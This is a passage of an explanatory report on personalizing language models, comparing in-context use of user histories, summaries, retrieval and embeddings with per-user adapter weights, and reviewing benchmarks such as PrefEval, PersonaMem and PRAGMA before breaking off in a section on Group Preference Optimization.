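# Personalizing a language model through the prompt or through separate weights for each user

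## The two ways to fit a language model to one person

Personalizing a language model means making it answer each person according to what that person has chosen, written or said before. The usual way of training a chat assistant works against this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train one model on all of them. A reader who prefers two-sentence answers and a reader who prefers two-page answers then get the same sort of answer unless they ask for something else.

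A developer can fit a language model to one person by changing its input or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. In the first approach, a shared model receives part of the person's record along with each new question, and its weights stay the same. In the second, the developer trains some weights on that person's data and loads them only when that person writes. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, named the same two strategies and chose the first because storing and serving a separate model for each of millions of users looked too expensive. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, later treated both as one operation that takes a general model and a user's profile and changes either the model's weights or its input.

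### What a user history contains

Both strategies start from a user history, which is a record of one person's past choices, ratings, survey answers or writings. Researchers mostly work with three kinds of user history.

- **Survey answers.** OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls of people in the United States, with the respondents' answers and demographic details.
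- **Preference pairs from identified people.** For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 participants from 75 countries rate answers from 21 language models in 8,011 live conversations, and linked each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a profile.
- **A person's own writing.** LaMP has seven tasks, such as writing the headline for a news article given the same journalist's earlier articles and headlines.

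### From a choice to a trained model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. π(y | x) denotes the probability of response y to prompt x. A model used to produce responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a given person chose, and a response y⁻ that the same person rejected.

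To learn from pairs, one needs a link between choices and numbers. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), usually called its reward, and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the two scores like this:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

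where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

Ordinary RLHF first trains a reward model, a network that outputs r, to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. It then trains the policy by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this reinforcement learning. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

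Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why nobody uses the formula directly. Solving for the reward, however, gives

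r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and the last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

L(θ) = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

E is the average over preference pairs, and θ stands for the policy's weights. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities before training. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the expression inside σ is log 4, and the implied probability of the person's choice is 80%. With β = 0.1 it is only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the policy further from its starting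 point. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the most weight in each update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss has no term that identifies a person, so if the preference pairs come from a crowd, DPO fits the policy to the crowd, as RLHF does. Personalization methods keep most of this training procedure and change the policy's input or whose pairs the loss averages over.

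### Why pooling fails when people disagree

Suppose two users, A and B, always prefer opposite responses when shown the same pair. A predictor that sees the prompt and both responses, but not who is asking, must make the same prediction for both users, so on each pair it is right about one and wrong about the other. Its average accuracy is exactly 50%, and a larger model or more data of the same kind would not improve it. A predictor that can tell A from B could reach 100%.

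Training on the pooled choices gives the same result. When half the labels favor each response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of zero, and the fitted model assigns each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If the two users disagree on a share d of pairs, the best possible average accuracy is 1 − d/2. If three quarters of a large group prefer one response, the fitted gap is log 3, or about 1.1 points, and the model always predicts the majority's choice, which is wrong for the remaining quarter. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this "systematic bias toward the majority" to a single shared reward model. In principle, the fix is simple. The score r(x, y) is replaced with one that also depends on the user, r(x, y, u), and the rest of Bradley–Terry stays the same.

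*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often users disagree in three datasets. In P-SOUPS, at least one of six users dissents on every pair, and a majority vote matches each user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time, which is nearly the two-user case of A and B. But P-SOUPS is synthetic, and its makers deliberately gave the simulated users opposing tastes. In a set of Reddit summaries labeled by people, the five most active annotators disagreed on 49% of pairs, and the majority vote matched each of them 81% to 87% of the time.

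That leaves much less to gain, and some of that may be out of reach because people do not always repeat their own choices. Dong and colleagues therefore bound the possible benefit from below by what a pooled model already achieves and from above by how consistent each person is. A method that performs well on P-SOUPS may add little for five annotators who mostly agree about summaries.

### A longer input or different weights

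Let H_u be the history of user u. The two approaches are then:

In-context personalization: π(y | x, H_u; θ)

Per-user weights: π(y | x; θ + Δ_u)

With personalization through the prompt, everyone shares θ, and A and B get different responses because their histories, H_A and H_B, are different texts. With separate weights, the input can be identical, and the responses differ because training on each person's data has changed the weights by a different Δ_u. The first method reduces to the shared policy π(y | x; θ) when the history is empty, and the second does when Δ_u is zero. Salemi and Zamani tested the two together, using a model with one user's weights that reads items from the same user's history.

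The first formula relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any training step. A prompt for personalization might open with several earlier questions from the user, each with two responses labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and end with the new question. These context examples are often a small part of the user's history, since a program can search it for the entries closest to the new question. The model then continues the text, and the examples shift the probabilities of what it writes. Because the model reads the examples anew for each request, a choice the user made a minute ago can affect the next response. However, nothing in the procedure forces the model to use the labels. It might respond instead to the topics in the history, or to the style of all the responses, including the ones the user rejected.

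For the second formula, the obstacle is size. An adapter gets round it by restricting Δ_u to a form that takes few numbers to describe. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the model has a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, A with d rows and r columns and B with r rows and k columns, so that the model computes with

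W = W₀ + AB

The rank r is small. Full training of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536. For FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, Salemi and Zamani put a complete copy at 45 gigabytes and a rank-8 adapter at 55 megabytes. An adapter is personal only if it is trained on personal data. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that train one adapter for all users from methods that train one for each user. Only the latter have a Δ_u in the sense used here.

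Meta-training belongs with the first formula, though it does involve training. An off-the-shelf model has had little practice at inferring one person's taste from a handful of labelled pairs, and meta-training supplies the practice. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, treat each user as a separate small task. A training step draws a user, places some of that user's pairs in the prompt, holds back another pair from the same user, and adjusts θ so that the model does better on the held-back pair. In symbols, the procedure looks for

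min over θ of E_u E [ L(x, y⁺, y⁻ | N other pairs from u; θ) ]

where L is a preference loss such as DPO's. Over many users, the only thing that helps consistently is to use the examples in the prompt, because the next user may want the opposite. A new user then needs no training at all: the weights are final, and the few pairs go into the prompt. Group Preference Optimization applies the same idea to a small predictor that works from the language model's internal representations of text.

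Some designs combine features of both formulas. Wang and colleagues compute temporary "fast weights" from a user's pairs while the model is running, using a fixed update rule that needs no training run for that user. The method changes the weights for each user, as in the second formula, but it draws directly on the user's history at the moment of use, as in the first.

### Predicting what someone prefers and writing it

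So far this report has not distinguished judging responses from producing them, but a large share of the published results concern only judging. A preference predictor, usually a reward model, scores or compares responses for a given person but does not write them. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs on which the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Ranking two finished texts correctly does not directly benefit a user of a chat assistant, because the assistant still has to write the better one.

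Several methods use a predictor to steer a policy. Best-of-N sampling draws several responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Reward-guided decoding applies the score during generation by adding a multiple of the predicted reward to the log-probability of each candidate token. The policy can also be trained further against the predictor, as in RLHF. All of these methods assume that a predictor that ranks pairs of responses well will also steer the policy well.

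Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested that assumption for reward-guided decoding and found that it mostly failed. They first measured what they call policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score used during writing ranks a user's held-out pairs correctly. On the Reddit summaries, the ranking of methods by reward model accuracy was only weakly related to their ranking by policy accuracy (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on model size).

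They then compared generated titles for researchers' papers with the titles the researchers had written. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model with a shared reward model (85% pairwise accuracy) or a personalized one called LoRE (66%) gave almost the same word overlap with the true titles, 45.96 and 45.97 on a 100-point scale. Without steering, the overlap was 45.46. Another shared reward model gave the highest policy accuracy at that size, 78%, but lowered the overlap to 38.91. Titles are short, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether a text suits someone, so the near-ties deserve some caution, though a drop of more than six points is harder to attribute to these limitations.

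The gap also appears outside personalization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive relation between the accuracy of ordinary reward models and the quality of the policies trained on them. Equally accurate models could produce quite different policies. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one meets the particular user's needs. They report that scores on these pairs predict policy quality better than scores on earlier personalized test sets do. But the rank correlation is only 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, across six reward models, which is too few to rule out chance.

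A policy trained with DPO can also predict preferences. The ratio π_θ / π_ref serves as its reward, and one can use it to compute a pairwise accuracy. That accuracy measures how the policy ranks texts supplied by someone else, but doesn't show what the policy would write itself.

The choice of test set limits what an evaluation can measure. OpinionQA offers fixed answer options, so it can test only prediction. PRISM contains ratings of responses that existing models wrote, so a new response has no rating until a person or another model judges it. LaMP's writing tasks include the text the person wrote, but they treat what the person wrote that day as what the person would want.

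## Describing the user in the prompt, and how much history fits

When a model has not been specially trained to read user histories, in-context personalization depends mostly on what the developer puts in the prompt. The developer can include the history nearly unchanged, as labeled preference pairs, or use a stated persona, which describes the user in words. A language model can also summarize the history, or a search program can select the few past items closest to the new question.

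Suppose an invented user, Marta, has been asking an assistant questions for a year and now wants to know what to charge for a wedding cake. Her prompt could open with any of these:

| Kind of information | Sample for Marta |
|---|---|
| Raw preference pair | She asked how to keep focaccia from drying out. Chosen: "Wrap it while it is barely warm. Freeze what you won't sell by evening." Rejected: "Great question! Focaccia is a beloved Ligurian bread with a long history..." |
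| Stated persona | "Marta is 46, lives in Porto and owns a bakery with two employees." |
| Written summary | "Wants short answers with figures she can use the same day. Rejects compliments and background. Sells mainly to cafés. Raised her prices in March." |
| Retrieved items | Two pairs from her history that concern pricing, one about a café's croissant order and one about delivery charges. |

The persona helps with the content of the answer (a bakery has ingredient and labor costs) but doesn't indicate that Marta dislikes compliments. The focaccia pair hints at this, but the model has to infer what separates the two responses, and it could just as easily infer that she has no interest in Liguria. The summary gives the model an interpretation in advance, which may be right or wrong. Retrieval finds history on the right subject but may leave out the focaccia pair, which shows her taste in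 answers most clearly.

### Descriptions of a person against the person's own choices

Demographic facts are the cheapest kind of information, since a sign-up form can collect them. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, used the OpinionQA survey data to test how far such facts go. They found that people with the same demographics and ideology often hold different opinions. A prompt that combined demographics and political ideology with the respondent's most relevant earlier answers raised accuracy by up to seven points. So past opinions carry information about a person that a demographic description lacks, though the best prompts used both. Surveys are probably a favorable case for demographics, because many of the questions are political and party allegiance predicts a good deal. It's hard to think of a demographic fact that would predict Marta's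 patience with long answers. (The experiments on Group Preference Optimization, in the next section, include a similar comparison with prompts that only describe a group.)

Models also rely on group stereotypes when they have better evidence. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations written for 1,000 invented users who reveal their tastes in passing, for instance by asking for help with an email that mentions dinner. Across six OpenAI models, accuracy was 48.9% when a taste fitted the stereotype for that kind of person, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype, although the conversation contained the evidence in all three cases. A stated persona gives a model more material for stereotyped guesses, which fail for the users who most need personalization, those whose tastes don't fit the stereotype.

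When the history consists of a person's own writing, a record on a similar topic helps mainly if it comes from the same user. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave a small model, Flan-T5-base, one past record with each question from six LaMP tasks and varied the record's source. A record on a similar topic by someone else improved results on tagging films and titling scholarly papers but worsened them on the other four tasks. A random record by the same user did better on most tasks, and a similar record by the same user did best on almost all of them.

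Wu and colleagues then paired the input of one record with the response of another. This usually did no harm, as long as the user had written or approved the responses. The exception was product rating, where the response is a number from 1 to 5 and means little without the review it belongs to.

Half the responses in preference pairs are ones the user rejected, so a model that is this insensitive to which label goes with which response may imitate the rejected style too. A later section describes how reversing the labels can reveal this.

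The cleanest comparison of raw history with summaries is in *PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 100 synthetic users has a conversation history of about 160,000 tokens. Some questions ask for advice that depends on how two of the user's habits have changed over four to eight dated conversations. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was consistent with that history ("alignment") and whether it was explicitly based on the relevant evidence ("grounding").

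Yu and colleagues gave the models exactly the right conversations, so no search was needed. GPT-5-mini reached 78% alignment but only 17% grounding. When they replaced the conversations with short summaries of the same evidence, its alignment rose to 99% and its grounding to 86%. Qwen3-30B, an open model, improved from 73% to 100% on alignment and from 26% to 97% on grounding.

This is strong evidence that raw conversations are hard to use, even when they are the right ones. It is weaker evidence that summaries would work in a product, because these summaries came from the benchmark's own annotations and contained little beyond what the question needed. A product would have to summarize Marta's year in October without knowing that she will ask about wedding cakes in November.

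### How many pairs fit

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Suppose a prompt is 50 tokens long and each response 300. A preference pair then takes 650 tokens, and the number that fits is roughly the window size divided by 650:

| Context window | Preference pairs |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | about 12 |
| 128,000 tokens | about 195 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | about 1,500 |

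The true figures are a little lower, because the window also has to hold the instructions, the new question and the answer.

Even the middle row is plenty for most of the data researchers use. The participants in PRISM, for example, held about five conversations each. The limit starts to matter when a system records everything a person does. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built histories for 200 users from 30 days of social media activity. These average around 400,000 tokens, or about 600 pairs. *DynamicMem* (June 2026), a benchmark with tests at five quarterly checkpoints, has histories of more than two million tokens per user, too long for even a million-token window.

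A developer can fit more items in the prompt by dropping part of each one. Without the rejected responses, each item takes 350 tokens and a 128,000-token window holds about 365 of them, but the prompt no longer shows what the user turned down. Trimming does less harm when the items are a person's own writing. When Wu and colleagues kept only the responses and used the freed space for more records, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for film tagging rose from 0.571 to 0.626. Complete records had often exceeded the small model's input limit.

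Long prompts also cost more to process at every request, as covered in the section on costs. A more basic question is whether a model uses the two-hundredth pair at all.

### What models use of a history that fits

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of questions whose usual answer is wrong for the user. For example, a user says early on that they don't like jazz, and much later asks what to do in New Orleans. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations between real people and chatbots separate the two. Each of the 1,000 pairs of preference and question comes in three forms: the user states the preference outright, reveals it by accepting or refusing options, or mentions it in passing during a conversation about something else. A judge model checks whether the final answer respects the preference. Zhao and colleagues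 checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong.

Most of the models, which date from 2024, followed an outright preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of conversation, or about 3,000 tokens. Any current window holds 3,000 tokens many times over, so space was not the problem. A simple experiment with newer models shows more of what was. Before the question, Zhao and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's stated preferences. On questions about restaurants while traveling, the share of answers that followed the preference was:

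| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could find and apply the user's preference when reminded to, but rarely did so otherwise. After 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens), the reminder no longer helped. For o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, the reminder worked as well at 103,000 tokens as at 3,000.

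The best-known PrefEval result, that models followed preferences less than 10% of the time after ten turns, describes 2024 models that weren't reminded to consider those preferences. Even in the same paper, o1-preview did better. Only some models failed to find a plainly stated preference in 100,000 tokens. The failure to use a known preference has lasted longer, and later tests still find it.

PrefEval also has a multiple-choice form, in which the model picks one of four answers. Scores on this form are far higher, and without any reminder, the best of six models picked correctly 74% of the time at 3,000 tokens. Recognizing a suitable answer is easier than writing one, as with the preference predictors in the previous section, but the options may also reveal the answer. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if a user dislikes something, the three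 wrong options tend to share the disliked feature, so the right one stands out even to a model that knows nothing about the user. When they showed a single option and asked whether it suited the user, scores fell much closer to chance. Researchers still use the four-option form, as in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents that tests on it with 50 distracting turns. A high PrefEval score in a recent paper may therefore be weak evidence of what a model would write.

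#### Preferences that the user never states

People seldom state their preferences outright to a chatbot, and the newer tests account for this. Guo and colleagues' benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic users, who express their preferences in ways that range from direct statements to hints that become clear only across several conversations. The histories run from 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote free-form answers, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it, and general quality.

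Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. One comparison kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the filler to the end, which put the hints farther from the question. Scores dropped even more, which suggests that distance matters as well as total length. The declines were steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which were also the best at following preferences. The other models followed so few preferences that their scores had less room to fall. Each condition ran only once, so small differences between models mean little.

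In PersonaMem-v2, by contrast, removing irrelevant conversations from the history did not significantly improve frontier models' scores, which ranged from 37% to 48%. Its histories come in versions of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the longer version adds coding and mathematics conversations that have nothing to do with the user. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models have more trouble interpreting hints about the user than finding them.

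These two findings conflict less than they seem to. RealPref starts at 2,000 tokens, while PersonaMem-v2 tests nothing shorter than 32,000, so much of the decline may occur before that point. This would fit PrefEval's curves, which drop most steeply in the first few thousand tokens. The filler also differs. PersonaMem-v2's includes debugging sessions, which are easy to tell apart from a chat about someone's life, whereas RealPref's includes small talk. A developer probably gains little by trimming a history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens if that removes only obviously irrelevant material, but cutting it to the few passages that matter can help, as the PRAGMA summaries showed.

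PersonaMem-v2 also tested whether models can tell the user's preferences from other people's. This matters when raw conversations are pasted into a prompt, because users sometimes include other people's words, such as a message from a friend. Accuracy on this task was only 17.5%, with wide variation between models. If Marta asks for help with an email from a supplier who loves long introductions, the model may well conclude that she loves them too.

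#### Preferences that change

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original PersonaMem, a benchmark that focuses on how users change over time. In one example, a user likes pizza, discovers a gluten allergy some sessions later, and then asks for food recommendations. The benchmark has 20 invented users and more than 180 histories of roughly 32,000, 128,000 or one million tokens. The model chooses among four answers, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant facts.

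The 15 models tested included GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, and the best reached about 52% accuracy. The models were better at answering questions about why a preference had changed than at making recommendations that fit the current one, averaging 72% on the first task and 43% on the second.

PersonaMem-v3, published in August 2026, tests newer models on a broader set of tasks. Its histories start from real records of what people liked, saved and skipped on social media. Each synthetic user combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, to protect their privacy. GPT-5.5 then wrote the personas, messages and chatbot conversations. With the full history in the prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% overall and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 53.7%, when it worked as an agent that searched the history with file tools instead of reading all of it.

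The best scores were 52% in April 2025 and 53.7% in August 2026, but the tests are too different to conclude that models haven't improved. The older test is all multiple choice, while the newer one includes drafting posts, ranking a feed and deciding whether to interrupt the user. Scores for warning someone about an impending mistake were between 8% and 13%. On the part closest to the old test, answering properly after a preference has lapsed, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% with the full history. The original PersonaMem scores come from models that are several generations old, so they don't show the limit of current models.

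Jiang and colleagues also sorted the results by how far back the earliest relevant evidence lay. In all eight combinations of model and method, accuracy was lowest for evidence in the middle of the history. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern with documents and called it "lost in the middle". As the paper acknowledges, results may be good for the oldest evidence simply because an interest that shows up in the first week has had more time to recur, but the dip in the middle is harder to explain this way.

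### Giving the model less to read

If a model leaves much of a long history unused, a developer might as well send less of it. PersonaMem-v3 compares the options directly by giving GPT-5.5 the same test with the full history, with a summary that the model wrote and kept up to date, and with facts retrieved by Mem0, a commercial memory product. Mem0 stores short dated statements about the user and retrieves those closest to the current question.

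| What GPT-5.5 received | Tokens per query | All tasks | Personalized chatbot reply | Lapsed preferences | Finding a half-remembered item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 417,200 | 53.4% | 46.6% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| Written summary | 5,300 | 49.4% | 57.7% | 79.7% | 6.2% |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 3,600 | 48.8% | 53.7% | 56.9% | 25.7% |

Overall, the summary scores four points lower than the full history and uses about one eightieth of the tokens. It beats the full history by 11 points on ordinary chatbot replies, the task closest to the subject of this report. It does worse mainly on tasks that need an exact detail, and is almost no help in finding a half-remembered post. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the summary scored higher even overall, at 51.5% against 47.7%.

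#### Retrieval by similarity

A retrieval system usually turns each past item into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same with the new question and puts the nearest few items into the prompt. Older systems instead count the words each item shares with the question.

Sending only retrieved conversations can work better than sending the whole history. In PRAGMA, when questions depended on particular past events, GPT-5-mini's answers were consistent with the user's history 67% of the time with the full 160,000 tokens and 90% of the time with only the retrieved conversations. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 44% and 81%. In RealPref, a one-sentence reminder worked about as well as retrieval for the GPT-5 models at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval was clearly better at 247,000. Models that handled long histories less well already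 needed retrieval at 142,000.

Retrieval misses anything that doesn't resemble the question. Marta's dislike of compliments should shape every answer she gets, but a search for "wedding cake price" is unlikely to return the focaccia pair that shows it. The problem is worse when the answer depends on several items. On PRAGMA's questions about shifting habits, similarity search that returned up to ten conversations found 62% of the relevant ones on average and never found all of them for any question.

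Retrieval can also return outdated facts. An old statement about planning a cruise is still the closest match for a question about holidays, even after the cruise is over. When a preference had lapsed, answers based on Mem0's facts relied on it 51.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for answers based on GPT-5.5's own summary.

#### Choosing records by usefulness

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, argue that a record similar to the user's question isn't necessarily useful for answering it. Marta's history might contain a question about icing a wedding cake, which is the nearest match to her new question but doesn't help with price. The croissant order is more useful because it shows how she likes a calculation laid out. The records also have to work together, since two that repeat the same point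 waste space and two that conflict can make the answer worse than either would alone.

Their method, PURPLE, begins with an ordinary similarity search that returns 20 records. A small network then gives each record h a score f(h) between 0 and 1, taking into account both the question and the other records. During training, the scores determine the probability of choosing any ordered set of K records p₁, ..., p_K:

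P(p₁, ..., p_K) = ∏ₖ f(pₖ) / (S − f(p₁) − ... − f(pₖ₋₁))

S is the sum of all the scores. The formula, known as the Plackett–Luce model, describes drawing records one at a time without replacement, each with a probability proportional to its score. With three records scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second is 0.6 × 0.3/0.4, or 45%.

For each training question, PURPLE draws 32 such sets of records and puts each one in the prompt of a language model whose weights stay fixed. It then measures the probability that the model assigns to the user's actual response. If a set makes this response more probable than average, PURPLE raises the scores of the records in that set; otherwise, it lowers them. After training, PURPLE puts the five highest-scoring records in the prompt.

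On film tagging, PURPLE raised accuracy over similarity search from 47.2% to 49.6% with Llama 3 8B, and from 56.6% to 57.0% with the 70B version. Improvements on the other LaMP tasks were mostly of similar size, though one of the three quality measures for scholarly titles fell slightly. People who compared 250 pairs of rewritten tweets preferred PURPLE's version to that of another selection method 57.2% of the time. The gains are real but modest, and they seem to shrink as the language model gets stronger.

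One ablation does support the argument about interactions. When Yuan and colleagues scored each record independently, accuracy at identifying citations fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. When they used ten or fifteen records for tweets instead of five, the results got slightly worse, even though all the records fit easily in the prompt.

PURPLE's main drawback is that training it requires examples of the response each user wanted, which LaMP supplies but a chat service mostly doesn't have. Yuan and colleagues also trained it separately for each task. Like any retrieval system, it leaves some of the user's history out of the prompt, and it chooses only from the top 20 results of an initial similarity search.

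#### Written and learned summaries

A summary can cover the whole history and still be short. The simplest way to get one is to ask a language model for it. In SynthesizeMe, by Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), the model first proposes explanations for a user's past choices, for instance that Marta rejected a response because it opened with a compliment. It keeps the explanations that help predict her other choices and writes a persona from them. The finished prompt also contains a few of her most informative past choices. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, SynthesizeMe improved accuracy by 4.4% when a language model judged which response a user would prefer. FSPO, which a later section covers, also has the model infer a description of the user before it answers.

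PLUS, by Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), trains the summarizer itself. A reward model takes the summary and two responses and predicts which response the user chose. Reinforcement learning rewards the summarizer for text that makes those predictions more accurate, while the reward model learns to use the summaries. The summarizer will therefore tend to drop a detail such as "lives in Porto" if it never helps predict a choice.

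PersonaMem-v2 includes a trained summary for histories too long to condense in one go. The system splits the history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and updates a memory M of at most 2,048 tokens after each one:

Mᵢ = f_θ(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Cᵢ is the new chunk, and f_θ is the same language model that later answers the question from the final memory alone. The model must select what to keep before it receives the question, and it is rewarded only if its answer suits the user. After this training, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on free answers. The same model trained to read the full 32,000 tokens scored 53.8% and 56.0%. GPT-5-Chat, given the full history and no additional training, scored 45.6% and 46.2%.

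The comparison with GPT-5-Chat favours the small model, which was trained on 18,000 examples from the pipeline that produced the test. The comparison between the two trained versions is fairer, and it showed no measurable loss in performance from using a memory one sixteenth the length of the history.

Other summaries do lose information, partly because they are rewritten repeatedly. In PersonaMem-v3, each update dropped or rephrased about 14% of the lines in GPT-5.5's summary. Raising the size limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the share of facts that survived in some form from 63% to 91%, but accuracy improved only slightly, and evidence from the middle of the history remained the least well used. In 22% of the failures with written summaries, the needed information was missing from the model's context. With the full history, 18% of failures occurred because the model missed evidence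 that was present.

A summary also turns a guess into a statement. If Marta chose short answers about baking because she was reading them with flour on her hands, "wants short answers" will be wrong when she asks about a lease. The raw pairs all concerned the kitchen, which a model could use as evidence that the preference might not apply elsewhere, but that evidence is lost once the summary replaces them.

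Rewriting conversations into short facts can make evidence easier for the model to use, but less likely to reach it. Yu and colleagues traced evidence through several memory systems, using questions where the user proposes a decision that conflicts with their own history. A-MEM, which keeps the raw conversations, preserved 99% of the relevant evidence, retrieved 49% of what it had preserved, and produced answers that reflected 63% of what it had retrieved. For Mem0, which rewrites conversations into short facts, the figures were 78%, 20% and 81%. Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 31% of the evidence reached the answer with A-MEM and about 13% with Mem0.

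#### User embeddings

The shortest description of a user is a set of embeddings, which people can't read. An embedding is a vector that a network has learned to produce. A language model already turns each input token into an embedding, so a separate encoder can compress part of a user's history into a few embeddings and feed them to the model directly.

User-LLM, by Ning, Liu and colleagues (2024), first trains an encoder on sequences of user activity, such as the films a person has rated. The language model then receives the encoder's output vectors through cross-attention, which lets each step of its computation use them as well as those of the text. PERSOMA, by Hebert, Sayana and colleagues (2024), embeds each past interaction, written as text, and condenses the results into a fixed number of vectors that are placed before the prompt like extra words. The small predictor in Group Preference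 Optimization also takes each example as a single vector.

If a pair takes up one position instead of 650, a thousand pairs fit into a window of a few thousand tokens. It is less certain that one vector can hold what matters about a pair. User-LLM and PERSOMA both used film ratings as test data, where a short code for "liked this thriller" covers most of what there is to know. Marta's two focaccia answers differ in tone and length, and training an encoder to predict the next film does not reward it for preserving either.

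Embeddings are also less convenient than a text prompt. The encoder has to be trained on many users' data, and its vectors work only with the language model it was trained with, so changing the model requires training the encoder again. Marta could read a written summary and delete the line about her prices in March, but she can't correct a vector. A developer who can send the language model only text can't insert a vector.

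## Group Preference Optimization, a small model that predicts preferences from examples

User-LLM and PERSOMA feed their vectors to the language model, which has to learn to use them. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead trains a separate small transformer, the type of network language models are built on. This transformer reads a handful of a group's past preferences as vectors and predicts how much the group will like something new. The language model produces the vectors but doesn't take them as input, and its weights never change.

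A "group" here can be any set of people, from a country or religious community to a single person. The method is meant for cases with many groups and little data on each. Fine-tuning a model for every group requires more answers than most groups have given. Earlier survey experiments had also shown that describing a group in the prompt brings a model only slightly closer to that group's opinions.

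### One token for each question, answer and score

GPO starts with a dataset for each group. Each item consists of a question q, a possible answer r, and a number y for how strongly the group prefers that answer. In a survey, y is the share of the group that picked the option. For example, if 40% of a group say they worry about drought "a lot", 40% say "a little" and 20% say "not at all", this one question gives three items, with y values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

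The base language model reads each question together with one answer and produces a vector for every token. GPO averages these vectors into one:

x = π_emb(q, r)

It then attaches the score y to x. The result, (x, y), is a single token for the small transformer. Here "token" means one position in a sequence of vectors, not a piece of a word.

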